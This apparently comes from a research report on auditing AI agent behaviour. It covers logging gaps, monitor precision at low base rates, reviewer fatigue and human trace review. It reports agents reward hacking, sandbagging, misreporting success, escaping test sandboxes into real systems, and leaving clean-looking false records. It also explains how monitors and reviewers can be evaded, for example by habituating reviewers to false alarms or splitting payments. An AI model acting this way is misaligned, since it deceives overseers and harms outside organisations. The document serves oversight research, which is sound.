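Some logs record that an action happened but not what it was. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call logged without the query or the data it returned. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a similar problem in a test of a monitor on recorded workplace tasks. The records identified browser clicks by element number, without the text of the button or link. In two harmful runs, the monitor's first filter let the crucial click through because the record didn't show what the agent had clicked.

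*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample log format for agents that call other agents, with fields for the workflow, the parent step, both agents' identities, the skill used, the time and the outcome. This format would solve most of the problems described so far, but it has no field for the content of a request. A reviewer who found the day 2 entry would see that an agent had successfully updated a contact but wouldn't see the address. Leaving content out does protect customers' private data and passwords. One compromise is to log only the parts of a request that a rule depends on, such as contact addresses and bank details.

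### Records that expire

On day T, a service that keeps entries for r days still has an entry from day t only if T − t ≤ r. The reviewer needs this to hold for every member of the witness set, and r may differ between services. If the directory log goes back 14 days, the entry from day 2 is gone after day 16, three days before the payment on day 19. If the real supplier complains on day 50 that it hasn't been paid, the reviewer needs a directory log that goes back 48 days, but a payment log that goes back only 31.

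The earliest step therefore needs the longest retention, even though it looked least important in this case. A company might keep payment records for years for its accountants but delete records of changes to contact details after a month. Legal duties to keep logs, where they apply, set only a minimum. Once older records expire, every history begins at the retention cutoff, which moves forward each day. With no record of the change, the contact address would appear to have always been there.

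### Records held elsewhere

The confirmation email came from a mailbox that the agent could use. If an outside provider hosts the mailbox, the provider has the login records, and the company sees only a message from the address on file, which looks exactly like a genuine confirmation.

Outsiders investigating someone else's agent have even less evidence. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence about one attack. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to identify the account behind an agent. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, in something the agent will read. The company that hosts the model then searches its logs for that string within a narrow period. This works only if the agent is still active, the host cooperates and the operator isn't running the model privately. It wouldn't recover the agent's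 earlier actions in other services.

Two companies may also disagree about what their records mean. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) considers a case in which one company's agent delegates a task to another's, harm follows, and the companies dispute whether anyone authorised it. The paper's design is meant to let a third party check the record without trusting either company.

### Records the agent can write

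An agent with broad access might be able to edit the log of its own actions. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At the second, the log is append-only, which prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, the log is hash-chained: each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so changing an entry breaks the chain from that point on. At the highest level, digital signatures let an outsider check the record. Of the existing approaches they surveyed, only two made tampering detectable.

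Tampering shows up as a broken chain or as a disagreement between the agent's trace and a service's own log. If a company has only one log and it is unprotected, tampering may not show up at all. None of these protections stops an agent from making a false entry. Zhang and colleagues store logs where agents cannot reach them, but note that a malicious agent can still try to leave a trace that looks clean. For example, the office agent could add "confirmed by phone" to the supplier's record without making the call, and a signed log would preserve that note unchanged. The reviewer would need the phone records to check whether the call took place.

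### Standards and identifiers in 2026

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to steps such as invoking an agent or running a tool, and to fields such as the agent's identifier. If different agent products used these names, a reviewer wouldn't need to translate between their logs.

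The conventions still allow logs to omit a lot. They require an agent identifier only "if applicable" and a conversation identifier only "when available", and they exclude message text unless the operator opts in. Even a recorded conversation identifier may not link all the logs of a three-week job, which could span many conversations. Mishra and Sharad add that OpenTelemetry can carry an identifier for the delegated task but doesn't define one, so two companies could each invent their own. The conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

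*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. One such standard, SPIFFE, issues cryptographic identities to running programs. Another, OAuth, lets a person grant software limited access without handing over a password. The reviewer was missing a field in the directory log that named the office agent. Either standard could help supply that name, provided the directory recorded it.

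The proposal includes linking agents' actions to their identities in logs, but it leaves open how to make those logs tamper-proof and doesn't discuss retention. It initially excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, the demonstration was still at the planning stage.

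Researchers are also working out what makes a good agent identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) requires that no two agents in a domain share one. A version number or a fingerprint of the model's weights fails this test, because every agent built from the same release shares it. The paper prefers identifiers that operators can generate cryptographically, without a central registry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends persistent identifiers for individual agents and sub-agents. But a unique identifier isn't necessarily persistent. If an operator can create a new one at any time, the same agent could appear under one name on day 2 and another on day 9.

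Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, software that sits between the agent and its tools. It labels each action with an identifier for the delegated task and records which task led to which. In a small trial, this added 247 bytes per action, or about 3 MB for all 12,000 actions in the supplier example, so storage is hardly an obstacle. The gateway misses any action that doesn't pass through it. Their minimum list of seven fields omits the item affected, and the design deliberately avoids inspecting content. From these fields alone, the reviewer would know that the agent had changed something in the directory on day 2, but not which supplier's record it changed or what the new address was.

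## Choosing which activity a person will read

Once a company has joined its logs, a reviewer could in principle follow everything an agent did, but doing so for the supplier example alone would take about 129 hours. A company with hundreds of agents can have people read only a tiny share of the record, so the rule for choosing that share determines which harm they can find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company used to watch some high-risk tests of its models live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the other transcripts afterwards. During some of those tests, its models broke into the systems of outside organisations, and Anthropic found out months later.

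### How precision falls as harm gets rarer

Usually a monitor does the picking. It scores each run, and a person reads the runs that score above some threshold. How much of that reading is worthwhile depends on the monitor's precision, which follows from the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Out of N runs, bN are harmful, and the monitor flags dbN of those. It also flags f(1 − b)N of the harmless ones. So

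precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor detects 90% of harmful runs at a 5% false positive rate. Each day the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful runs and about 5,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, a precision of about 0.18%. Reading all the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 835 hours, so the company would need more than 100 full-time readers to find nine harmful runs a day.

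This argument comes from intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins to computer systems. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson assumed these frequencies, but the conclusion is much the same whenever intrusions are this rare. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare an event is when judging what an alarm means.

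Catching more of the harmful runs barely helps the reviewers. If the monitor in the example caught all ten, they would get one more true alert and still have the 5,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

A higher base rate helps a lot, as the same monitor's results on 100,000 runs show:

| Harmful runs | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
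|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 50 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

The last row is typical of a test set, and a company that expected the same 95% precision in real work would get far less. Which row describes real work depends on what the company counts as harm. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them and of evading monitoring in a similar share. At that rate, a reviewer would find a real case in roughly one of every four alerts. Stealing money from a supplier is presumably much rarer than exaggerating in a status report.

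Axelsson also asked how much data a detector should examine before anyone can say it has missed something. If a monitor with a 5% false positive rate scores each of the office agent's 12,000 actions separately, it produces about 600 false alerts in that one run. Scoring the run as a whole produces at most one alert, but a reviewer would need more than ten minutes to check it. The estimate of 835 hours is therefore too low for a company whose agents work for weeks at a time.

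### What monitors achieve in tests

The monitor in the example is about as good as the ones researchers have measured. In October 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent traces from software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the traces, confirmed 1,014 as benign, and labelled the other 1,676 with behaviours that could spoil an evaluation. These were mainly reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability. METR produced nearly all of the sandbagging by instructing a model to do it, then having another model edit mentions of those instructions out of the recorded reasoning. The dataset has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking.

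METR's monitors split each trace into chunks, repeat the first five messages with every chunk for context, and ask an AI model for a score from 0 to 10. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because it was roughly the rate its researchers could handle during an evaluation. A company with 100,000 runs a day and a similar number of staff would need a much lower rate and would catch less.

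Some of the misses were blatant. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the scoring software measured only a thousandth of the actual time. The monitor gave the trace a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR also warns that sandbagging may look benign in any single trace and that finding it might require comparing many traces. The supplier payment poses the same problem, because a monitor that reads in chunks would probably never process the day 2 and day 19 entries together.

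MALT is also too small to show whether a monitor can reach the low false positive rates needed when harm is rare. With 1,014 confirmed benign traces, one false alarm gives a false positive rate of about 0.1%, roughly eleven times the 0.009% in the example. The remaining 8,229 traces don't solve this, because METR only presumes they are benign and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Trying to catch more of the cases also produced more false alarms for the researchers to review. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers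 With False Alarms*, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false positive rate, that ratio would arise if 3% to 4% of runs involved misbehaviour. If only one run in 10,000 did, reviewers would face far more false alarms for each real catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. Their first conclusion needs a qualification. To estimate the base rate, one subtracts the expected false alarms from the share q of runs that the monitor flags:

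b = (q − f) / (d − f).

With harm in 2% of runs, the example monitor flags 6.7% of all runs, and the formula correctly returns 2%. With harm in only 0.01% of runs, a small error in the assumed false positive rate makes the estimate unusable. If the company assumes a rate of 5% and the true rate is 4.9%, the estimate is off by about 0.12 percentage points, twelve times the actual rate of harm.

The false positive rate also depends on which harmless runs the monitor has to judge. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, argues that honest failures are the hardest to judge. An agent's score can exceed its real progress because it cheated or because it made ordinary mistakes, and mistakes are much more common. To tell these apart, Kezendirane had a small AI agent match orders to delivery records. The agent could raise its completion score without doing the work, for example by removing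 difficult orders from the list. Replays showed exactly what the agent had done in each of the 60 episodes. It tried to cheat in 14 and failed honestly in 35.

A small model used as the monitor caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With a differently worded prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, appeared to do much better, catching 9 attempts and flagging one honest failure. With so few episodes, though, its true false positive rate on honest failures could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. Two hand-written rules did best, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm, because they described the known ways to cheat exactly.

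Rules don't cover a trick that nobody has thought of, and the better model, Gemini, didn't catch one either. Kezendirane scripted 25 episodes in which the agent padded its list with extra orders to raise its score. Gemini usually described the padding correctly but never flagged it. In payment fraud, the counterpart of an honest failure is a supplier that really has changed its email address and then its bank. A monitor strict enough to flag the agent's fraud because of those two changes would flag that supplier too.

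Results on older models may also make monitoring look easier than it now is. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

People who have seen too many false alarms investigate new ones less carefully or stop investigating them, which security teams call *alert fatigue*. When Axelsson wrote, no experiments had measured how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so he used research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. In the example above, 99.8% are false. A reviewer employed to read alerts may persist for longer than a plant operator, who has other things to do,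 but the gap between 50% and 99.8% is large.

Axelsson also repeats the old advice that burglars should attack an alarmed building during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An outsider who could get an agent to do odd but harmless things could similarly get reviewers used to false alarms before attempting something harmful.

Anthropic uses automated monitors to check the environments in which it trains its models, and a person decides what to do about each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. This doesn't prove that fatigue caused the dismissals, and the flags concerned training environments rather than agent runs. But the dismissals show that a monitor's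 detection rate is only an upper limit on what the monitor and its reviewers detect together.

Even reviewers who never tire can miss most of the harmful runs that the monitor flags. Five people who each review alerts for eight hours a day, at ten minutes per alert, get through 240 of the 5,000 alerts. If they review them in no particular order, they will read about 4% of the day's harmful runs, although the monitor flagged 90%. To get through all the alerts, they would have to spend less than 30 seconds on each.

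Reviewing the highest-scoring runs first should help, provided harmful runs score near the top. METR found that most of its monitors rarely gave any score between 0 and 10, so a reviewer is left with many runs scored 10 and can't use the scores to rank them.

### Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts

A company can also pass the alerts to a second monitor before a person sees them. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the reviewers in the example would receive about 8 true alerts and 250 false ones, or 43 hours of reading instead of 835. Two AI models reading the same trace will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the actual reduction would be smaller. Anthropic ran a very large two-stage search like this in 2026, after a simpler search had missed something.

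On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, looking at runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. In these tests the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. By the next day the staff had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems because someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third.

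Because there were many transcripts and little time, the staff had relied on an AI agent to search them. In August, while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, Anthropic found that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems.

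The fourth incident was outside the material under review, so no monitor had scored it. If a search covers a share c of the harmful runs and detects a share d of those it covers, it finds a share cd of all harmful runs. Tests of the monitor measure only d. A company can estimate c only by counting its runs from an independent source, such as the bills for the computing they used.

Anthropic next widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including non-security tests, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person more than 750 working years at ten minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

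This is fairly good evidence that no similar break-in remained in those 481 million transcripts, but weaker evidence about anything else. The staff already knew what the four incidents looked like when they designed the wider search, so finding them again was an easy test. The first stage also discarded 98% of the transcripts because they lacked signs of internet access, but an agent can do plenty of harm inside a company's own systems without internet access. At the 5% false positive rate of METR's tests, the second stage would have left people with 460,000 transcripts to read, so a search on this scale has to use a very strict threshold or trust the AI reviewer's judgement.

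That judgement can be wrong about a whole incident. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on this incident, the new live monitors caught it, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and these monitors treated this as true and classified the harm as not real.

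### Random samples, high scores and high stakes

When a monitor can recognise the harm, a company gets the most true alerts for its effort by reading the highest-scoring activity. In the example, a flagged run is about 18 times as likely to be harmful as a run picked at random. But under this rule nobody reads slow, low-scoring activity, however long it continues. The four acts in the supplier fraud would all score low, so the agent could repeat the scheme with a new supplier every month and stay below the threshold.

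Selecting by stakes means reading all activity of certain kinds, such as payments above some amount or changes to bank details, whatever its score. If 0.8% of the office agent's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of agent activity, the reviewer would have 96 actions to read, which would take 16 hours at ten minutes each. Of the four records, these would include only the day 19 payment, though a rule about bank details would add the day 9 email. Selecting by stakes is still useful if the reviewer works backwards from each payment, but that takes longer than ten minutes. A dishonest employee who knows that the company reads every payment over $10,000 can also avoid review by asking the agent for two payments of $6,000.

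Random sampling is the only one of these methods that gives low-scoring activity the same chance of being read as everything else. It is also the fairest check on a monitor, because it can turn up harm that the monitor scored as safe. However, most of the reading finds nothing. Reviewers who read 5,000 of the 100,000 daily runs at random do as much work as they would reading the monitor's alerts, but they should expect to find one harmful run every two days instead of nine a day. Ruling harm out also takes a lot of reading. If a random sample of n runs contains no harm, the base rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so a company would have to read 30,000 clean runs, about 5,000 hours of work, to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful.

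Random audits might also deter misbehaviour that they don't catch. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this with an economic model. In the model, even rare audits can make good behaviour the agent's best choice if three conditions hold: the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance what will be audited, and the developer can make the penalty in training as large as necessary. Otherwise, agents that still misbehave respond to more auditing by putting more effort into concealment, and auditors can end up catching a smaller share of them. The model assumes that agents weigh up penalties, and nobody has measured how well it describes real ones. Deterrence also offers little help against an agent misled by a forged email, because that agent doesn't intend to misbehave.

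How well random sampling catches distributed harm depends on what the company samples. If it picks 5% of single actions, the chance that all four records of the supplier fraud are sampled is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If it picks 5% of whole runs, the chance is 5%, but the reviewer then has 12,000 actions to read in a single run. If the fraud were spread over several runs, the chance of sampling all of them would shrink in the same way as for single actions. The company could also pick 5% of suppliers and read everything that any agent did concerning them in the past month. The chance of having all four records is again 5%, and there might be only a few dozen entries to read per supplier. This requires logs that the company can search by supplier and that go back to day 2.

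## Reading the record of one agent run

Suppose the company's sampling rule picks the office agent's run for review. The trace would easily pass a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, since 12,000 actions at only 100 tokens each come to 1.2 million. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a reviewer just over 52 hours to read at 238 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult reading non-fiction.

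Few people would read a trace word for word, because much of it is machine formatting, repeated text and long tool results. The time people spend on a trace when their job is to find the mistakes is a better guide to the work involved.

### How long people take to label a trace

Researchers who study agent failures have people read traces and mark what went wrong. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with debugging experience labeled 148 traces of agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. The raw traces averaged about 287,000 tokens for the research questions and 617,000 for the bug fixes, which would take roughly 15 and 32 hours to read in full at a normal speed. The annotators took 30 and 40 minutes, enough time to read only 2% or 3% of the text.

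Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of 20 minutes each, which brought the total to nearly two hours per trace. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that this work costs about $38 a trace, assuming $20 an hour. At that rate, a company that reviewed all of its 100,000 daily runs would spend $3.8 million a day. The researchers changed the labels on only about 5% of the steps they reviewed. This suggests careful labelling, but people may also be reluctant to change someone else's labels. Nobody checked facts outside the trace, and Deshpande and colleagues note that doing so would take longer. A reviewer who doubted the supplier's new email address would have to check outside the trace, for example by phoning the supplier.

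Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set a narrower task. Three experts read 184 logs of failed runs, looking for the step that caused each failure. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Step t is a decisive error if

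Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The experts had to imagine how a corrected run would have gone, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers also limited the number of long logs because these were complex to label, so a typical log from the same systems may take longer than 27 minutes.

In the supplier example, a different action on day 2, day 9 or day 19 would have prevented the loss. The definition therefore picks the change of address on day 2, the entry that looks most like clerical work. It also assumes that the reader already knows the run went wrong.

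MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of 14 types of multi-agent system failures, began with about 200 traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six experts read the traces, and three of them labelled the same 15 and agreed closely. But the office agent finished its task, and the failures in MAST mostly show in the trace as an unfinished task or a wrong answer, as *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) points out.

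These 2025 figures come from short runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, averaging 35 steps each. Its researchers judged that labelling even these by hand alone would cost too much, so an AI model drafted the labels and two people checked them against the complete trace. The office agent's run, at 12,000 actions, is about 340 times as long as the average run in that study. Deshpande's annotators spent around 75 seconds on each recorded step of a bug fix, and at that pace one careful pass through the office agent's run would take about 245 hours.

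More time wouldn't necessarily settle which steps were wrong. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the annotators agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students with a written rubric judged whether agents had completed their tasks, and kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked which of 1,373 steps in 50 failed runs were errors, and kappa was only 0.54, although they had to cite evidence for each error. The two studies used different traces, and kappa also depends on how common errors are, so the gap is not a precise measure. Still, it makes sense that people find it easier to judge an outcome than a step. Reviewers of the office agent would probably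 all agree that it had paid the invoice. They might well disagree about whether the change of address was a mistake.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

Annotators know they are looking for errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that came closer to ordinary use. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which can operate a web browser, run code and work with files. Its interface shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

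In the first study, published with the others in February 2026, participants used the agent to run three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the participant and agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

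The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry showing three items in the cart, but the cart held two. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

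Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* display explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick next to each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They could also open the full record.

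| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The participants' written explanations are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants also did worst with the flowchart, which emphasised the process most. On average, they ranked the full record highest for checking an answer and lowest for how much they liked using it.

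The final study combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the supporting text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new interface, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

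| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Share of all judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Participants found errors faster, but they did not find more. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from their judgements of correct answers. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The sample is too small to be sure of any of these results. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Over all judgements, the new interface saved 12 seconds.

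Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have raised people's confidence. They prepared the displays by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A specification for the supplier payment might include "Supplier has confirmed the new bank details", with a tick and a link to the email from the address on file. A list of assumptions could help more, but only if it included the assumption that the address on file belonged to the supplier.

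The three studies suggest that full records and summaries both have drawbacks for reviewers, and the new interface didn't resolve this. Reviewers need the details because an error can be in a single detail of one step. But a full list overwhelms people, who then check what is easy to check, such as arithmetic. A summary is manageable, but it hides errors of execution, where the agent follows a sensible plan and carries out one step badly. Even the four steps of the supplier fraud look like good practice in a summary. Neither the list nor the summary shows what the agent didn't do, such as call the supplier on a number from an old contract.

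### Defects that pass the tests

Participants in those studies mostly looked for wrong facts. The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, from October 2026, used code, where the researchers could plant a defect and track how people responded. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two were correct. Two had a blatant defect, which made the automatic tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect, which the tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

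For example, one function had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. When they missed one, they were usually confident anyway, rating their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Few of them had simply accepted the agent's work. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but the checking often went wrong at a later point:

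| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading and editing the code directly. The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, came when people checked in a general way, for instance by asking the agent to look over its own code, without thinking about what might be wrong. In five cases they had the revealing evidence on screen but misread it. A reviewer of the supplier payment could fail in the same two ways, by never asking who had entered the contact address, or by finding the agent's name in the directory log and not realising that it invalidated the confirmation.

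Participants did better after seeing how their first three solutions had performed, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the gain. Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

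A visible failure may also have made participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and across the whole experiment participants did no better on silent defects after a blatant one than on those before it. If the effect is real, an office agent that makes one obvious mistake and then works correctly for a week would get little extra scrutiny by the end of that week.

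The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate, typing and mouse use, hoping to find signs of real attention. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on the ones they missed. They spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure. A company that tracked how actively its reviewers clicked and typed could therefore reward those who miss defects. Time spent is a better sign, though part of the extra time went on fixing the defect after finding it.

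The detection rate ranged from 8% for one function to 75% for another, so the overall rate of 39% depends more on these six defects than on how well people review code in general. Four of every six functions were defective, so the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would catch a smaller share in real work, where defects are rarer.

### What an agent's own summary leaves out

A reviewer with no time to read the trace might read the agent's closing summary instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that such summaries mention about one action in eleven. They also measured how much of the log a reader could work out from the summary, by giving an AI model only the summary and asking it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. The model scored 0.2 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Some loss is inevitable, because a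 typical session had 59 actions and its summary made four claims. But summaries were almost as incomplete when the developer kept the agent's code as when the developer later changed it, so a reviewer can learn little about whether a run went badly from how incomplete its summary is.

The claims that the summaries did include were often about outcomes, such as "All tests pass", which a log can't always confirm. In the session with that summary, the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common such unsupported claims were by having an AI model compare claims with logs. A human coder checked 99 of the model's verdicts and accepted 36% of the claims, while the model had accepted 67%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall figure. The failed check is a warning for any company that plans to have one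 AI model verify another's summaries.

They also asked whether summaries describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. Let P be the sequence of planned actions, L the log and R the sequence implied by the summary, and let LCS(X, Y) be the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both X and Y in the same order. Then

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|,

repair = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|.

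Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Repair is positive when the agent's summary resembles the plan more than the log. The median repair was zero, so summaries did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to favour the plan over the log. The correlation between divergence and repair was 0.55 across 2,327 sessions.

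This would be a serious problem for reviewers, because summaries would be most misleading when the agent had done something unexpected. But part of the correlation follows from the definitions. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, divergence is zero and the log contains the whole plan. The log then also contains anything the summary shares with the plan, so repair can't be positive. More generally, the highest possible repair rises with divergence. The measure also compares only broad types of action, so it can't detect whether a summary named the wrong file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

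An honest summary could hide the supplier fraud just as well. For example, the summary "Processed supplier invoices and kept contact details up to date" would be true of the office agent's three weeks of work.

### From honest mistakes to deliberate harm

All of these experiments concern mistakes within a single run, and none involved an agent or a person trying to cause harm, so applying the results to deliberate harm spread over several runs is an inference. The samples are small, and most of the participants were technology workers or programmers doing tasks invented for the study. It is also unclear how much a trace helps reviewers of real code. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment in which reviewers would see the changed code alone, the raw trace or selected evidence from it. The main measure would be the share of incorrect changes they approve, but the experiment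 is still a plan.

The case for the inference is that a reviewer of distributed harm must think of the right risk, find the evidence and understand it, as the participants had to, but with less help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people often failed at this even though the evidence was in one short function, nobody was hiding it, and they had been told that the tests were incomplete. An honest mistake can happen somewhere obvious, but someone who wants to steal money can choose steps that look routine and spread them over runs that different reviewers read.

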